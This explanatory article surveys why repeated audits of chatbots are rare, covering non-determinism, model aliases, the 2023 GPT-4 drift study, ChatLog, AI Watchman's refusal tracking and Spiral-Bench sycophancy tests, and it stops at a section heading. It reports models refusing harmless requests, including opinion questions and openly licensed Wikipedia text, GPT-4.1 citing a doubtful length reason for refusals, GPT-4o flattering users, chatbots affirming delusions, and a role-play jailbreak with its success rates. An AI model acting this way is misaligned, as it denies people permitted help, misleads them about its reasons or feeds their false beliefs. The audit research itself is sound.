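# Why longitudinal audits of large language models are rare: the practical obstacles to monitoring model behaviour over time

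## What a longitudinal audit is and how rarely one is done

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to reply to written requests, called prompts. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek run the best-known models on their own computers and let the public use them through chatbots, search engines and other software. They change these services often and do not always announce it. An audit is a systematic test of such a system by someone other than its maker, usually based only on its inputs and outputs. A longitudinal audit repeats the same measurement on several dates to track change.

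Researchers audited search engines, advertising systems and face recognition before they audited chatbots. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 of those studies, defines an algorithm audit as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior".

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) use the question "Am I eligible to vote in my state's primary election?" to argue for permanent monitoring. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot this question, in the same words, for ten states on the first of every month from January to June. Each month is one round, in which the researcher sends all the prompts, collects the answers and scores them. If the chatbot starts giving a wrong registration deadline in April, the six rounds will show roughly when the error began. A single round in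 June would show only that the deadline was wrong then. The researcher usually cannot fill in missing months later because, as Metaxa and Engler point out, past answers leave no public record.

Most auditors use an API, the interface through which a program sends prompts to a provider's model and receives answers, rather than a chat window. Each request includes an identifier, the name of the model the auditor wants. Some identifiers refer to a snapshot, a usually dated version that the provider says will not change. Others are aliases, general names that the provider switches to newer versions over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what providers disclose about such changes, gives the example of "deepseek-chat", which has worked without interruption since May 2024 while DeepSeek moved it through several versions of its model. An auditor who sent the voting question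 to "deepseek-chat" every month would have tested different models under the same name.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the auditor wants to know. An alias follows the model the public gets, while a snapshot keeps the model fixed so that the auditor can look for other changes. People who test through the chat window often cannot choose between them. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026), for example, could log only the date and the model name on the screen, because some platforms do not show users the exact build.

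### What stands between the question and the answer

Even a snapshot does not fix everything that affects a response, because the model is only one part of the service. The model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds. A provider can change them by further training, or compress them to save money. The provider usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's words. A safety filter, often a separate program, may block the question or the answer. A router may send one request to one model or machine and the next request to another. The computation also depends on particular hardware and software. Abraham and Bucknall add other parts that can change, including the tools a model may use, the documents it can look up and the amount of computation the provider allows per answer.

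Suppose that in April the chatbot stops answering the voting question and tells people to contact their election office. The provider may have retrained the model, added a line about elections to the system prompt, tightened the filter, or begun routing such questions to a cheaper model. Any of these changes could produce the same reply, and the auditor sees only the reply. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined reveals in its API responses which route a request took.

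In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to InfoQ (2025), the decline at first looked like normal variation but turned out to come from three separate bugs in the infrastructure, the routing and the software that compiles the model for its hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, which complicated the problem. The public knows the cause because Anthropic published a technical account. In it, as quoted by Willison (2025), the company also denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. An outsider with a perfect record of Claude's answers could have dated the decline, but could not have determined whether it came from a bug or from Anthropic deliberately lowering quality to save resources.

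### Why one changed answer proves little

A model sometimes gives different outputs to the same prompt even though nothing in the service has changed. This is called non-determinism, and part of it is intentional. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then normally picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token. Auditors who want repeatable results therefore tend to set it to zero.

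*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes repeatability at temperature zero as a false assumption built into much of today's testing. Outputs can still vary because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

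Rounding alone would give the same error every time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by running one large multiplication a thousand times on the same chip and getting results identical to the last bit. The errors vary because providers process many users' prompts together in batches, and, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the size of the batch can alter the order in which the chip adds numbers. So the arithmetic used to answer the voting question may differ slightly between a busy hour and a quiet one. Usually this doesn't affect the answer. But when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and every later word depends on that choice.

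*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), citing experiments by Atil and colleagues, reports that accuracy on the same test can move by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that removes the variation caused by batching, but only the provider can install it, not an auditor who reaches the model through an API.

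An auditor can send a model the same prompt many times. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman to track refusals, meaning answers that decline all or part of a request. They ran a few prompts 100 times each on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, asking it to repeat the text of a Wikipedia article. The model never refused to repeat "Skilled worker", but it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, even though it had not refused that article in earlier rounds.

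A single change should be interpreted differently for each of those two results. If an unchanged model refuses a prompt with probability p, two single attempts will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.375 at p = 0.75. An auditor who asked once a month would see the answer switch more than a third of the time and might report each switch as a change of policy. For the "Skilled worker" prompt, one refusal would deserve attention. Repeating a prompt reduces the uncertainty slowly. The standard error of an estimated refusal rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of attempts. At p = 0.75, it is about 14 percentage points with ten attempts and about 4 with a hundred.

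Averages over many questions also fluctuate. *AI in respiratory care* (2026) tested several chatbots on the same 60 binary questions on seven consecutive days and found no day-to-day trend in any of them. But ChatGPT-5 got 58 right on the second day and 54 on the seventh. Two teams, each testing on one of those days, would have reported accuracies of 97% and 90%, and anyone comparing the results could easily have concluded that the model had got worse.

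### How often anyone repeats an audit

Researchers have acknowledged the value of repeated audits for years, but most still test only once. Dai and colleagues observe that almost every audit of an online platform lists the lack of longitudinal data as a limitation, and that the few longitudinal audits end by calling for more. Recent medical papers follow this pattern. *Performance of large language models in mitral valve surgery patient education* (2026) states that it tested at a single point in time and that updates could change its results. *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* (2026) recommends future longitudinal evaluations.

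Nobody seems to have counted how rarely audits are repeated. Bandy sorted 62 audits by the behaviour they tested, the domain, the company and the method. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits*, did something similar for 176 audits and added countries, languages and the social groups under study. Neither review has a category for whether anyone repeated the audit. The claim that one-off audits are the norm is therefore probably right, but it rests on the judgement of people who work in the field, not on a count.

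The closest thing to a count of longitudinal audits is a review of whether studies repeated their prompts at all. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies from the first nine months of 2023 and checked whether the researchers had sent the same prompt more than once to see if the answers agreed. About 76% of the studies that used exam questions had not, nor had about 71% of those in which medical professionals graded the answers. If most teams do not repeat a prompt within a study, it would be surprising if many repeated one months later.

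Many papers would also be hard for others to repeat. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to search thousands of full-text evaluation papers for the date of testing, and only 18.4% gave one. Reporting is better in prominent journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier review of 159 medical papers from top-ranked journals, 50.9% of which gave the date. In radiology, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026) found the date of access in 35.8% of 246 studies and the exact model version in 27.6%. Without the date and version, a later team can ask the same questions but cannot tell how much time passed between the two tests or which model gave the first answers.

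*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated audits of TikTok's video recommendations more than three years after the earliest of them, using automated accounts that imitate users. TikTok had changed its web pages, so the team had to rewrite the code, and the original topics of interest were out of date. The replication took roughly nine person-months. One of the original studies had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but the replication found that watching a video did. Some of that difference may come from method, since the team's own findings could change with the choice of metric. They too end by calling for longitudinal audits.

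### Two audits that people did repeat

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The programs made more errors on darker skin. According to Dai and colleagues, later rounds of the project helped companies lower those error rates, though not eliminate them. Bandy credits the follow-up work with showing that publicly naming companies alongside their results can improve their products. It took a second audit to establish whether the companies had done anything about the errors.

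In October 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica reported that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude users by race, and in November 2017 it reported that Facebook still did. Academic researchers later studied how Facebook itself chose who saw an advert. According to Dai and colleagues, this series of audits found repeated violations of anti-discrimination law. Facebook removed one of the disputed targeting options in August 2020, and Bandy asked whether this reduced discrimination or merely hid it, which only another audit could answer. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) makes the same case for European platform regulation, where a long-running audit could show whether a company complies permanently or only for a while.

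### What gets in the way

Both series consisted of separate studies, each requiring its own effort. Measuring a language model repeatedly presents further difficulties, because the auditor has to keep rounds comparable while answers vary by chance and the measuring tool itself sometimes drifts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which scores from Perspective API, a widely used service for rating toxic text, shifted enough between periods to change the ranking of the models being compared.

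Refusals also change form over time. A newer model may give a polite summary where an older one declined to answer, and a program that searches for apologies will miss this kind of refusal. Someone then has to read the answers, which takes time and often requires knowledge of a language or a subject. Every round costs money in API fees, and the total multiplies because prompts must be repeated to account for non-deterministic output. Providers also retire models, which ends a series of measurements on a date the auditor did not choose. When the results do change, the provider has often disclosed nothing that would explain why.

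## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tested in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had got worse since its release. In July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published a paper that appeared to confirm this. OpenAI offered March and June snapshots of both GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5, so the researchers could ask both versions of each model the same questions.

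The first version of the paper covered four tasks: deciding whether a number is prime, responding to sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. The prime number task got the most attention. GPT-4's March snapshot answered 97.6% of those questions correctly and its June snapshot 2.4%. News outlets ran headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. A later version of the paper gives 84% and 51% for the same snapshots, because the authors had changed the test.

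The later version also added an opinion survey, a medical exam and several other tasks. These are some of its results:

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Programs that ran exactly as sent | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
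| Programs that ran once extra text was removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Happy numbers counted correctly, answer only | 27% | 32% | 32% | 28% |
| Happy numbers counted correctly, with step-by-step reasoning requested | 84% | 35% | 31% | 48% |

The researchers asked 100 sensitive questions, which a model is not supposed to answer directly, and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered fewer of them in June than in March. Its refusals, which in March tended to be a paragraph explaining why it would not help, became one-sentence apologies, and its average response shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. The researchers also tried a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals, which told the model to play an amoral chatbot. It worked far less often on GPT-4 in June, but it worked on GPT-3.5 almost every time on both dates.

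GPT-4 also became less likely to answer harmless questions. It picked an answer to 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March and to 22.1% in June, when it often replied that an AI has no personal opinions. This drop is the paper's most robust finding, since the results for primes and code depended heavily on how the researchers built and scored the tests.

### Five hundred primes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, soon looked at the test questions. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they pointed out that all 500 numbers the original researchers had picked were prime.

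On a test of 500 prime numbers, a model that always outputs "prime" scores 100%, while one that always outputs "not prime" scores 0%. Neither can distinguish primes from other numbers, so replacing the first with the second lowers the score by 100 points without any change in ability. If the test also contained 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, both would score 50%.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested the four snapshots on 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime in March and composite in June, while GPT-3.5 did the reverse. In most cases, none of the four did the calculation. When asked about 19,997, for example, the March version of GPT-4 listed the possible divisors, said that none worked without dividing by any of them, and concluded that the number was prime.

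Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added composite numbers to their test, which produced the revised figures. GPT-4's June score of 51% is about what a model would get by giving the same answer for every number on a list of half primes and half composites. The March score of 84% is harder to explain as guessing. If half the numbers were prime and the March snapshot still got 97.6% of those right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right.

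Some of the disagreement probably comes from which composites each team chose. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The revised paper included easier ones, such as 4,323, which is divisible by 3. It also printed a second attempt at 19,997, in which the March snapshot came much closer to real testing by writing out a quotient for each of 33 divisors. But the snapshot's reasoning was unreliable. For 4,323 it produced the correct quotient, 1,441, then reported a remainder and labelled the number prime.

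The happy-number results in the table help to identify what changed. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, as with 19 (82, 68, 100, 1). The researchers asked how many happy numbers lay in a short interval. When they asked only for the answer, the two GPT-4 snapshots did about equally badly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March snapshot's accuracy by 57 percentage points and the June snapshot's by 3, mostly because the June snapshot kept answering that there was exactly one. Narayanan and Kapoor had also noticed that, in the prime-number test, the June snapshot ignored the request to reason and answered only yes or no.

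### Code that failed because of its wrapping

For the coding test, the researchers took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that checks programs automatically, and submitted each response exactly as the model had written it. In June GPT-4 began to put formatting marks around its programs that make code display neatly in a chat window. LeetCode cannot run code with those marks, so the score fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. For the revised paper, the researchers stripped out the extra text, checked the code, and found that GPT-4 had improved from 52% to 70%.

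The authors did not withdraw the original result, because their prompt had asked for the code only and the June snapshot had not followed that instruction. That is a problem for anyone whose software passes a model's output straight to another program. In a separate test, they found that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and they now suggested this was one common cause of many of the changes. This test was also sensitive to small details. When they asked for a yes or no inside square brackets, GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because in June it capitalised the first letter.

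Formatting changes can also raise a score. In another test, GPT-4 answered questions using a program that searches Wikipedia, and its exact-match rate rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one March case, the model found the right answer but didn't give it in the format the program expected, so the program returned an error.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by distinguishing capability from behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which a company does not repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning, a cheaper form of further training that companies do regularly, affects which capabilities the model displays in response to a particular prompt. They read the paper as showing that behaviour had changed, without evidence that capability had been lost. This does not rule out a loss of capability, and they accept that a user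 whose prompts have stopped working may not care which of the two changed. In October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) described the general difficulty as prompt sensitivity, meaning that a test result may reflect a property of the model or only the wording of the question.

The two sides ended up disagreeing less than the headlines suggested. Zaharia confirmed that the authors were not accusing OpenAI of degrading GPT-4 on purpose, and Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general," whether either model was getting better or worse.

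### Asking the same version twice

GPT-3.5 answered almost all the opinion questions on both dates, but 27% of its answers changed between March and June. The researchers ran the survey twice on each snapshot to see how much of this change was due to non-determinism. Between the two runs, the March snapshot gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions and the June snapshot to 7.0%.

This comparison is called a null test, because the true difference is known to be zero and any difference it finds is noise. A study of drift needs one to tell whether a measured difference is larger than the noise. If GPT-3.5's answers had differed on 25% of the questions in the null test, a 27% difference between March and June would have been almost no evidence of a change. The null test differences were 2.8% and 7.0%, so 27% is strong evidence of one.

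The two figures apply only to GPT-3.5 on that survey. On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June, while its accuracy fell by about 4 points. The survey reruns cannot show how many of those answers would have differed between two runs on the same day. Noise varies from question to question, as Dai and colleagues found with their two Wikipedia articles, so each test needs its own null test.

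### ChatLog's daily record

Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University took measurements far more often during the same months for *ChatLog*. From 5 March 2023 they sent 1,000 questions to the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo" three times a day, and had 207 days of answers when they submitted their paper. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At OpenAI's price of $0.002 per thousand tokens, a day's 3,000 short answers would have cost a few dollars at most.

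They scored the answers by how many of their words also appeared in a reference answer. This is a crude measure, but it needs no human reader. The average barely moved for weeks at a time and then jumped:

| Period in 2023 | Average score |
|---|---|
| 5 March to 23 March | 0.282 |
| 24 March to 9 May | 0.297 |
| 10 May to 27 June | 0.296 |
| 28 June to 14 August | 0.246 |
| 15 August to 2 October | 0.246 |

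The drop on 28 June was more than twenty times the usual day-to-day variation. Tu and colleagues link the jumps to OpenAI's practice of moving the alias to a new version about two weeks after releasing it. The score only counts shared words, so the drop shows that GPT-3.5 had started to write differently but gives little evidence of whether its answers were worse.

The table also contains an early null test. Tu and colleagues split each of the two long stable stretches in half and compared the halves, which differed by no more than chance would explain. The test is less independent than it looks because they chose the stretches after seeing the data. But unlike a comparison of two runs from the same afternoon, it covers weeks of ordinary variation in OpenAI's service.

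They also ran a larger set of 38,730 questions once a month. On a test of recognising emotions in text, the model's score rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell to 25.1% in September. They describe the rise as a significant improvement and suggest that the fall may be due to random sampling. The split-half comparison does not provide a null test for the monthly questions, so there is no good reason to treat the two changes differently.

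### How small a change can a test detect?

A null test measures the noise, but an auditor who finds no change also needs to know how large a change the noise could have hidden. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats both as central and observes that neither the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nor ChatLog stated the smallest difference it could detect.

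Kaplan used two small open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. Two of the test sets each had 30 questions, with six wordings of each question. One tested whether the model would turn down power or resources it did not need, and the other tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. A third set had 35 harmful requests. Kaplan then fine-tuned the models on medical advice, replacing a known share of the good answers with subtly harmful ones to create real changes of different sizes to detect.

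For the null test, every version of each model answered every question twice. On the questions about power and resources, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Kaplan calculated a 95% confidence interval for each difference, and 2 of the 40 intervals excluded zero. That is the number expected by chance, so the noise estimates were about right.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as the change that a test would catch 80% of the time, and calculates it as 2.8 standard errors. Researchers conventionally count a result as more than chance if it is at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the other 0.84 is the margin needed for a real change to pass that threshold 80% of the time. With 30 questions, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the same kind of answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent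 models. With the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

The same arithmetic applies to the 100 sensitive questions from 2023. If the answers are treated as independent, the smallest detectable change was about 13 percentage points for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-3.5. The share of questions GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%, which is more than that minimum. The claim that GPT-3.5 became less cautious rests on a rise from 2% to 8%, or six extra answers, which is too small a change to detect with this sample.

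Rare behaviour is much harder to track. Kaplan estimates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent answers from each version. A better scoring program would not help much, since most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and only 2 to 16% came from the scoring.

Readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points depending on which server ran it. API users normally cannot choose the server, so a null test should be spread over several days. The amount of reasoning had a larger effect. One model, fine-tuned on data that was three-quarters harmful, looked almost unchanged when it could reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer 30 points less often than the same model trained on good advice. If a provider shortened its model's reasoning to save money, an auditor could see a large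 change even though the weights were the same.

Kaplan did not test closed models or updates by providers. The method also requires access to both versions, or at least a null test from before the change. An auditor following an alias cannot run that test once the model has changed.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, also compared responses from two dates, but under a single API name. They studied how chatbots respond to people who seem to be losing touch with reality. They started with Spiral-Bench, a public test in which one language model plays a trusting user, drawn to conspiracies or showing signs of mania, in a 20-turn conversation with the chatbot. Another model grades each reply for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion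 as true.

Spiral-Bench's creator tested ChatGPT-5 in mid-August 2025, shortly after its release, through the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest". Kirgis and colleagues used the same alias in early October and compared results on the 14 opening messages that both tests shared. The model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but in October good behaviour exceeded bad by a factor of the same order of magnitude.

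Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and the comparison relies on grades from GPT-5 itself. The two research assistants who also graded the October conversations found about two and a half times as much good behaviour as bad, a smaller imbalance than GPT-5 found. But ChatGPT-4o went through the same procedure on both dates and scored about the same each time. If a difference in the simulated user or the grading had caused the reversal, it should have affected ChatGPT-4o as well.

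The version probably changed, although Kirgis and colleagues write that it stayed the same. According to OpenAI's documentation, which they quote, the alias points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, and on 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares the new version with the one from 15 August. On difficult conversations involving signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27% to 93%. These are OpenAI's own tests, built around cases that its earlier models handled badly, but the dates and subject of the update closely match the reversal.

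OpenAI provides both API aliases so that developers can test the models used in ChatGPT, but the aliases did not behave the same way as ChatGPT itself. To compare them, the researchers had assistants hold the same conversations in the ChatGPT window, copying every message across by hand. ChatGPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as in the window. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse in the window, by a smaller margin.

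### What two dates can show

Two tests are enough to show that a model's answers have changed, if the difference clearly exceeds the noise. When the tests use snapshots, other people can check the result for as long as the provider keeps both versions available. Narayanan and Kapoor could add the missing composite numbers because OpenAI was still serving the March version of GPT-4. If the original researchers had tested an alias in March and again in June, nobody could have run further tests on the March model. OpenAI maintained snapshots for only a few months at the time, which limited how long such checks were possible.

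Testing on two dates does not show when a change happened, or whether it was the only one. A researcher who tested GPT-3.5 with ChatLog's questions on 1 April and 20 June would have found it stable. One who tested on 20 June and 10 July would have found a sharp drop. A third, testing on 10 March and 10 July, would have seen a moderate decline and missed the rise that came before it.

A change can also appear and be reversed between two tests. Kirgis and colleagues recount that in April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users so heavily that many called it unusable. OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. Tests of GPT-4o in March and June that year would probably have missed the change.

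## AI Watchman: tracking refusals through the summer of 2025

OpenAI began withdrawing the update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days of releasing it, so only someone testing almost daily could have been sure of catching it. AI Watchman, the system that Dai and colleagues built to track refusals, came closer to daily testing than most audits. From late June to early September 2025, it sent thousands of Wikipedia articles to models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, usually every week or two, and recorded which articles the models would not repeat. The results showed two apparent changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1 refused more pages about Israel, and GPT-5 began to refuse pages about abortion. The evidence for both is weaker than it looks in the graphs, mainly because AI Watchman requested each page only once per round.

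### Asking a model to repeat an encyclopedia

The researchers began with 401 topics studied by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that earlier research had found heavily censored on the Chinese web. They sorted these 421 topics into 52 categories. In June 2025 they searched Wikipedia for each topic and kept up to ten relevant pages. Some topics made poor search terms ("Non-U.S. Governments" returned pages about the US government), so the team asked GPT-4o for alternative phrasings. This produced 3,121 different pages.

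Wikipedia's editors constantly revise articles, so the team used a single revision of each page. They wanted DeepSeek to receive the same text in both languages, so they translated every page into Chinese with Microsoft's translation service instead of using Chinese Wikipedia's own articles, which differ in content.

Each prompt consisted of the words "repeat after me:", or their Chinese equivalent, followed by the article, so the auditor knows exactly what a full answer looks like. Wikipedia's neutral tone also makes it unlikely that anything except the subject will cause a refusal. But few people ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia article, and a model that won't recite "Medical abortion" might still answer questions about it. Requests to copy long texts can also trigger restrictions unrelated to the topic. The GPT models sometimes cited copyright, even though Wikipedia's licence permits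 copying.

A server sent the prompts to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the alias "deepseek-chat" every two weeks, because a round took about ten days. It also sent the articles every week to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate program that checks text for violent, sexual, hateful or otherwise harmful content. The GPT-5 series is short because OpenAI did not release the model until 7 August. A public website plotted the refusal rate for each category over time, and visitors could click on a line to see how each system had responded to each article.

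The website also had a line that imitated ChatGPT by counting a page as refused if either the moderation endpoint or the GPT model rejected it. The researchers used GPT-4.1 for July and GPT-5 from August, so the line's sharp fall in August does not show that either model changed.

### How a program recognises a refusal

Some refusals came back as error codes. GPT-5 sometimes returned an "Invalid prompt" error that OpenAI's documentation did not list, with a note about limiting access for safety reasons. DeepSeek's equivalent error was "Content Exists Risk". Other refusals were ordinary sentences, so Dai and colleagues went through each model's first-round responses by hand and collected the phrases it used to decline, such as "I can't comply with" and "beyond my current scope". In later rounds, a program counted any response containing one of the phrases as a refusal.

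The team built each list from the first round, so it caught every refusal in that round but could miss later ones if the model began to decline in different words. The program would also wrongly count a refusal if GPT-4.1 perfectly repeated an article that quoted someone saying "I'm sorry, but".

GPT-4.1's refusals often cited the article's length, including 103 of the 166 in its first round. From 15 August, AI Watchman retried after such refusals with only the article's first 19,000 characters, about the median length. It counted a refusal only if the model also refused the shorter text. The researchers doubted that length was the real reason. For example, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", citing its length and complexity, but it repeated longer articles in more than 380 instances.

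### Which results were stable

The systems refused only a small share of the articles. Some pages belong to more than one topic, which is presumably why a complete round has 3,774 entries rather than 3,121. The last column of this table counts pages that a system refused on some dates and not on others:

| System | Overall refusal rate | Refusals per complete round, summer 2025 | Pages with mixed results |
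|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 183 and 194 | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 29 and 44 | 62 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 89 or 90 | 92 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 94 to 98 | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 103 or 104 | 3 |

DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on sensitive Chinese topics in both languages, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. Its results hardly varied across repeated rounds, which shows that its treatment of these topics was not a chance result from a single round.

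The moderation endpoint was also stable. Most of its 92 pages with mixed results probably come from a comparison with July 2024 results from an older version. That version flagged 12 entries, while the current one flagged 89 or 90 in every complete round. It applied its violence category broadly, and 81.5% of what it flagged fell under that category, including descriptions of television police dramas and a passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

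GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were much less consistent. GPT-5 never refused more than 44 pages in one round, but 62 pages switched between refusal and compliance across its three rounds, so it must have answered most of the pages it ever refused at least once. One likely reason is that the GPT models usually generate their refusals one token at a time, which exposes them to the same randomness as ordinary answers. The moderation endpoint only scores a text, and DeepSeek's error codes suggest a similar filter.

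Incomplete rounds make some of the changes in the published rates misleading. DeepSeek's English refusal rate rose from 2.5% on 14 August to 4.7% on 29 August, but the second round covered only 1,480 entries, and the number of refusals fell from 96 to 69. The missing entries may have been mostly harmless ones. Dai and colleagues write that four of the five systems changed over time, but the evidence for the two DeepSeek series comes largely from incomplete rounds.

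GPT-4.1's first listed round, on 18 August, was also incomplete, with 2,650 entries. Its rate rose from 3.6% in that round to 4.9% and then 5.1%, but the first two rounds covered different sets of pages. The overall figure of 3.9% does not match any of the three rounds or their average, and the researchers do not explain why.

### Two abortion pages out of ten

On 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for the abortion category rose from 0% to 20%, the highest for any category since the team began testing the model. The website showed that the increase came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", which implies that the category has ten pages. GPT-4.1's results support this number, since its rate for abortion reached 30% about a week later with three refused pages.

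GPT-5 refused none of ten requests in the first round and two of ten in the second, which is weak evidence of a change. If its behaviour had not changed and it refused two of the 20 requests, the chance that both refusals would fall in the second round is about 24% (10/20 × 9/19). If the incomplete round on 29 August included all ten abortion pages and GPT-5 repeated every one, the chance falls to about 10% (10/30 × 9/29). Both figures are above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

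The calculation also assumes that someone chose the abortion category before seeing the results. AI Watchman tracks 52 categories for each system. If a jump of this size had a 2% chance of happening in each category, someone looking through all 52 would find at least one about 65% of the time.

A single refusal changes the refusal rate more in smaller categories. Abortion is one of five categories with only one topic, so each refusal changes its rate by ten percentage points. In the media and news category, which covers 25 topics, each refusal changes the rate by about half a point. GPT-5's total refusals also rose from 29 to 44 between its two complete rounds, and only two of the additional 15 were in the abortion category.

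The evidence for a change on Israel is a little stronger. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%, while related topics stayed fairly stable. If the topic had ten pages in each round, refusals rose from two to six. Chance alone would put at least six of those eight refusals in the later round about 8% of the time. Again, searching many categories makes it more likely that one will show a change this large by chance. Dai and colleagues also did not rerun the Israel prompts, so we don't know how consistently GPT-4.1 refused them.

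### A hundred attempts at four pages

The team investigated the abortion result further by sending four pages to GPT-4.1 100 times each. The model explicitly refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and "Abortion" 88 times. The other 12 responses to "Abortion" neither explicitly refused nor repeated the article. GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had never refused that page in the regular rounds. It never refused the control page, "Skilled worker".

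These reruns show that GPT-4.1 was consistently refusing some abortion pages in September, but not whether it had started doing so recently, because the team had no set of 100 attempts from July or August. The best evidence of a change is the page on anti-abortion movements. If GPT-4.1 had always refused it 75% of the time, the chance of seeing no refusals would have been 6% over two rounds and 1.6% over three. AI Watchman's retry rule makes both figures somewhat too low, since a refusal that mentions length counts only if the model also declines the shortened article. The researchers may also have picked this page because GPT-4.1 had not refused it, which would make it more likely that the earlier lack of refusals was due to chance.

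The control is also weak because Wikipedia's article on skilled workers is far shorter than its article on abortion, and length was the stated reason for most of GPT-4.1's refusals. A long article on an uncontroversial subject would have helped to separate the effects of topic and length.

The team did not rerun any prompts on GPT-5, the model in which the change first appeared. They conclude that "GPT's" refusals on abortion probably increased, but their additional evidence concerns only GPT-4.1. Their case is stronger because both models began refusing more abortion pages within about a week of each other, and both refused "History of abortion".

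In a 2026 article, Metaxa and Engler (Metaxa also co-created AI Watchman) recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. With 20 attempts per round, an increase from no refusals to five on a single page would have about a 2% chance of arising by coincidence. AI Watchman could then have detected a fairly modest change on one page, but each round would have cost much more.

### When refusals change form

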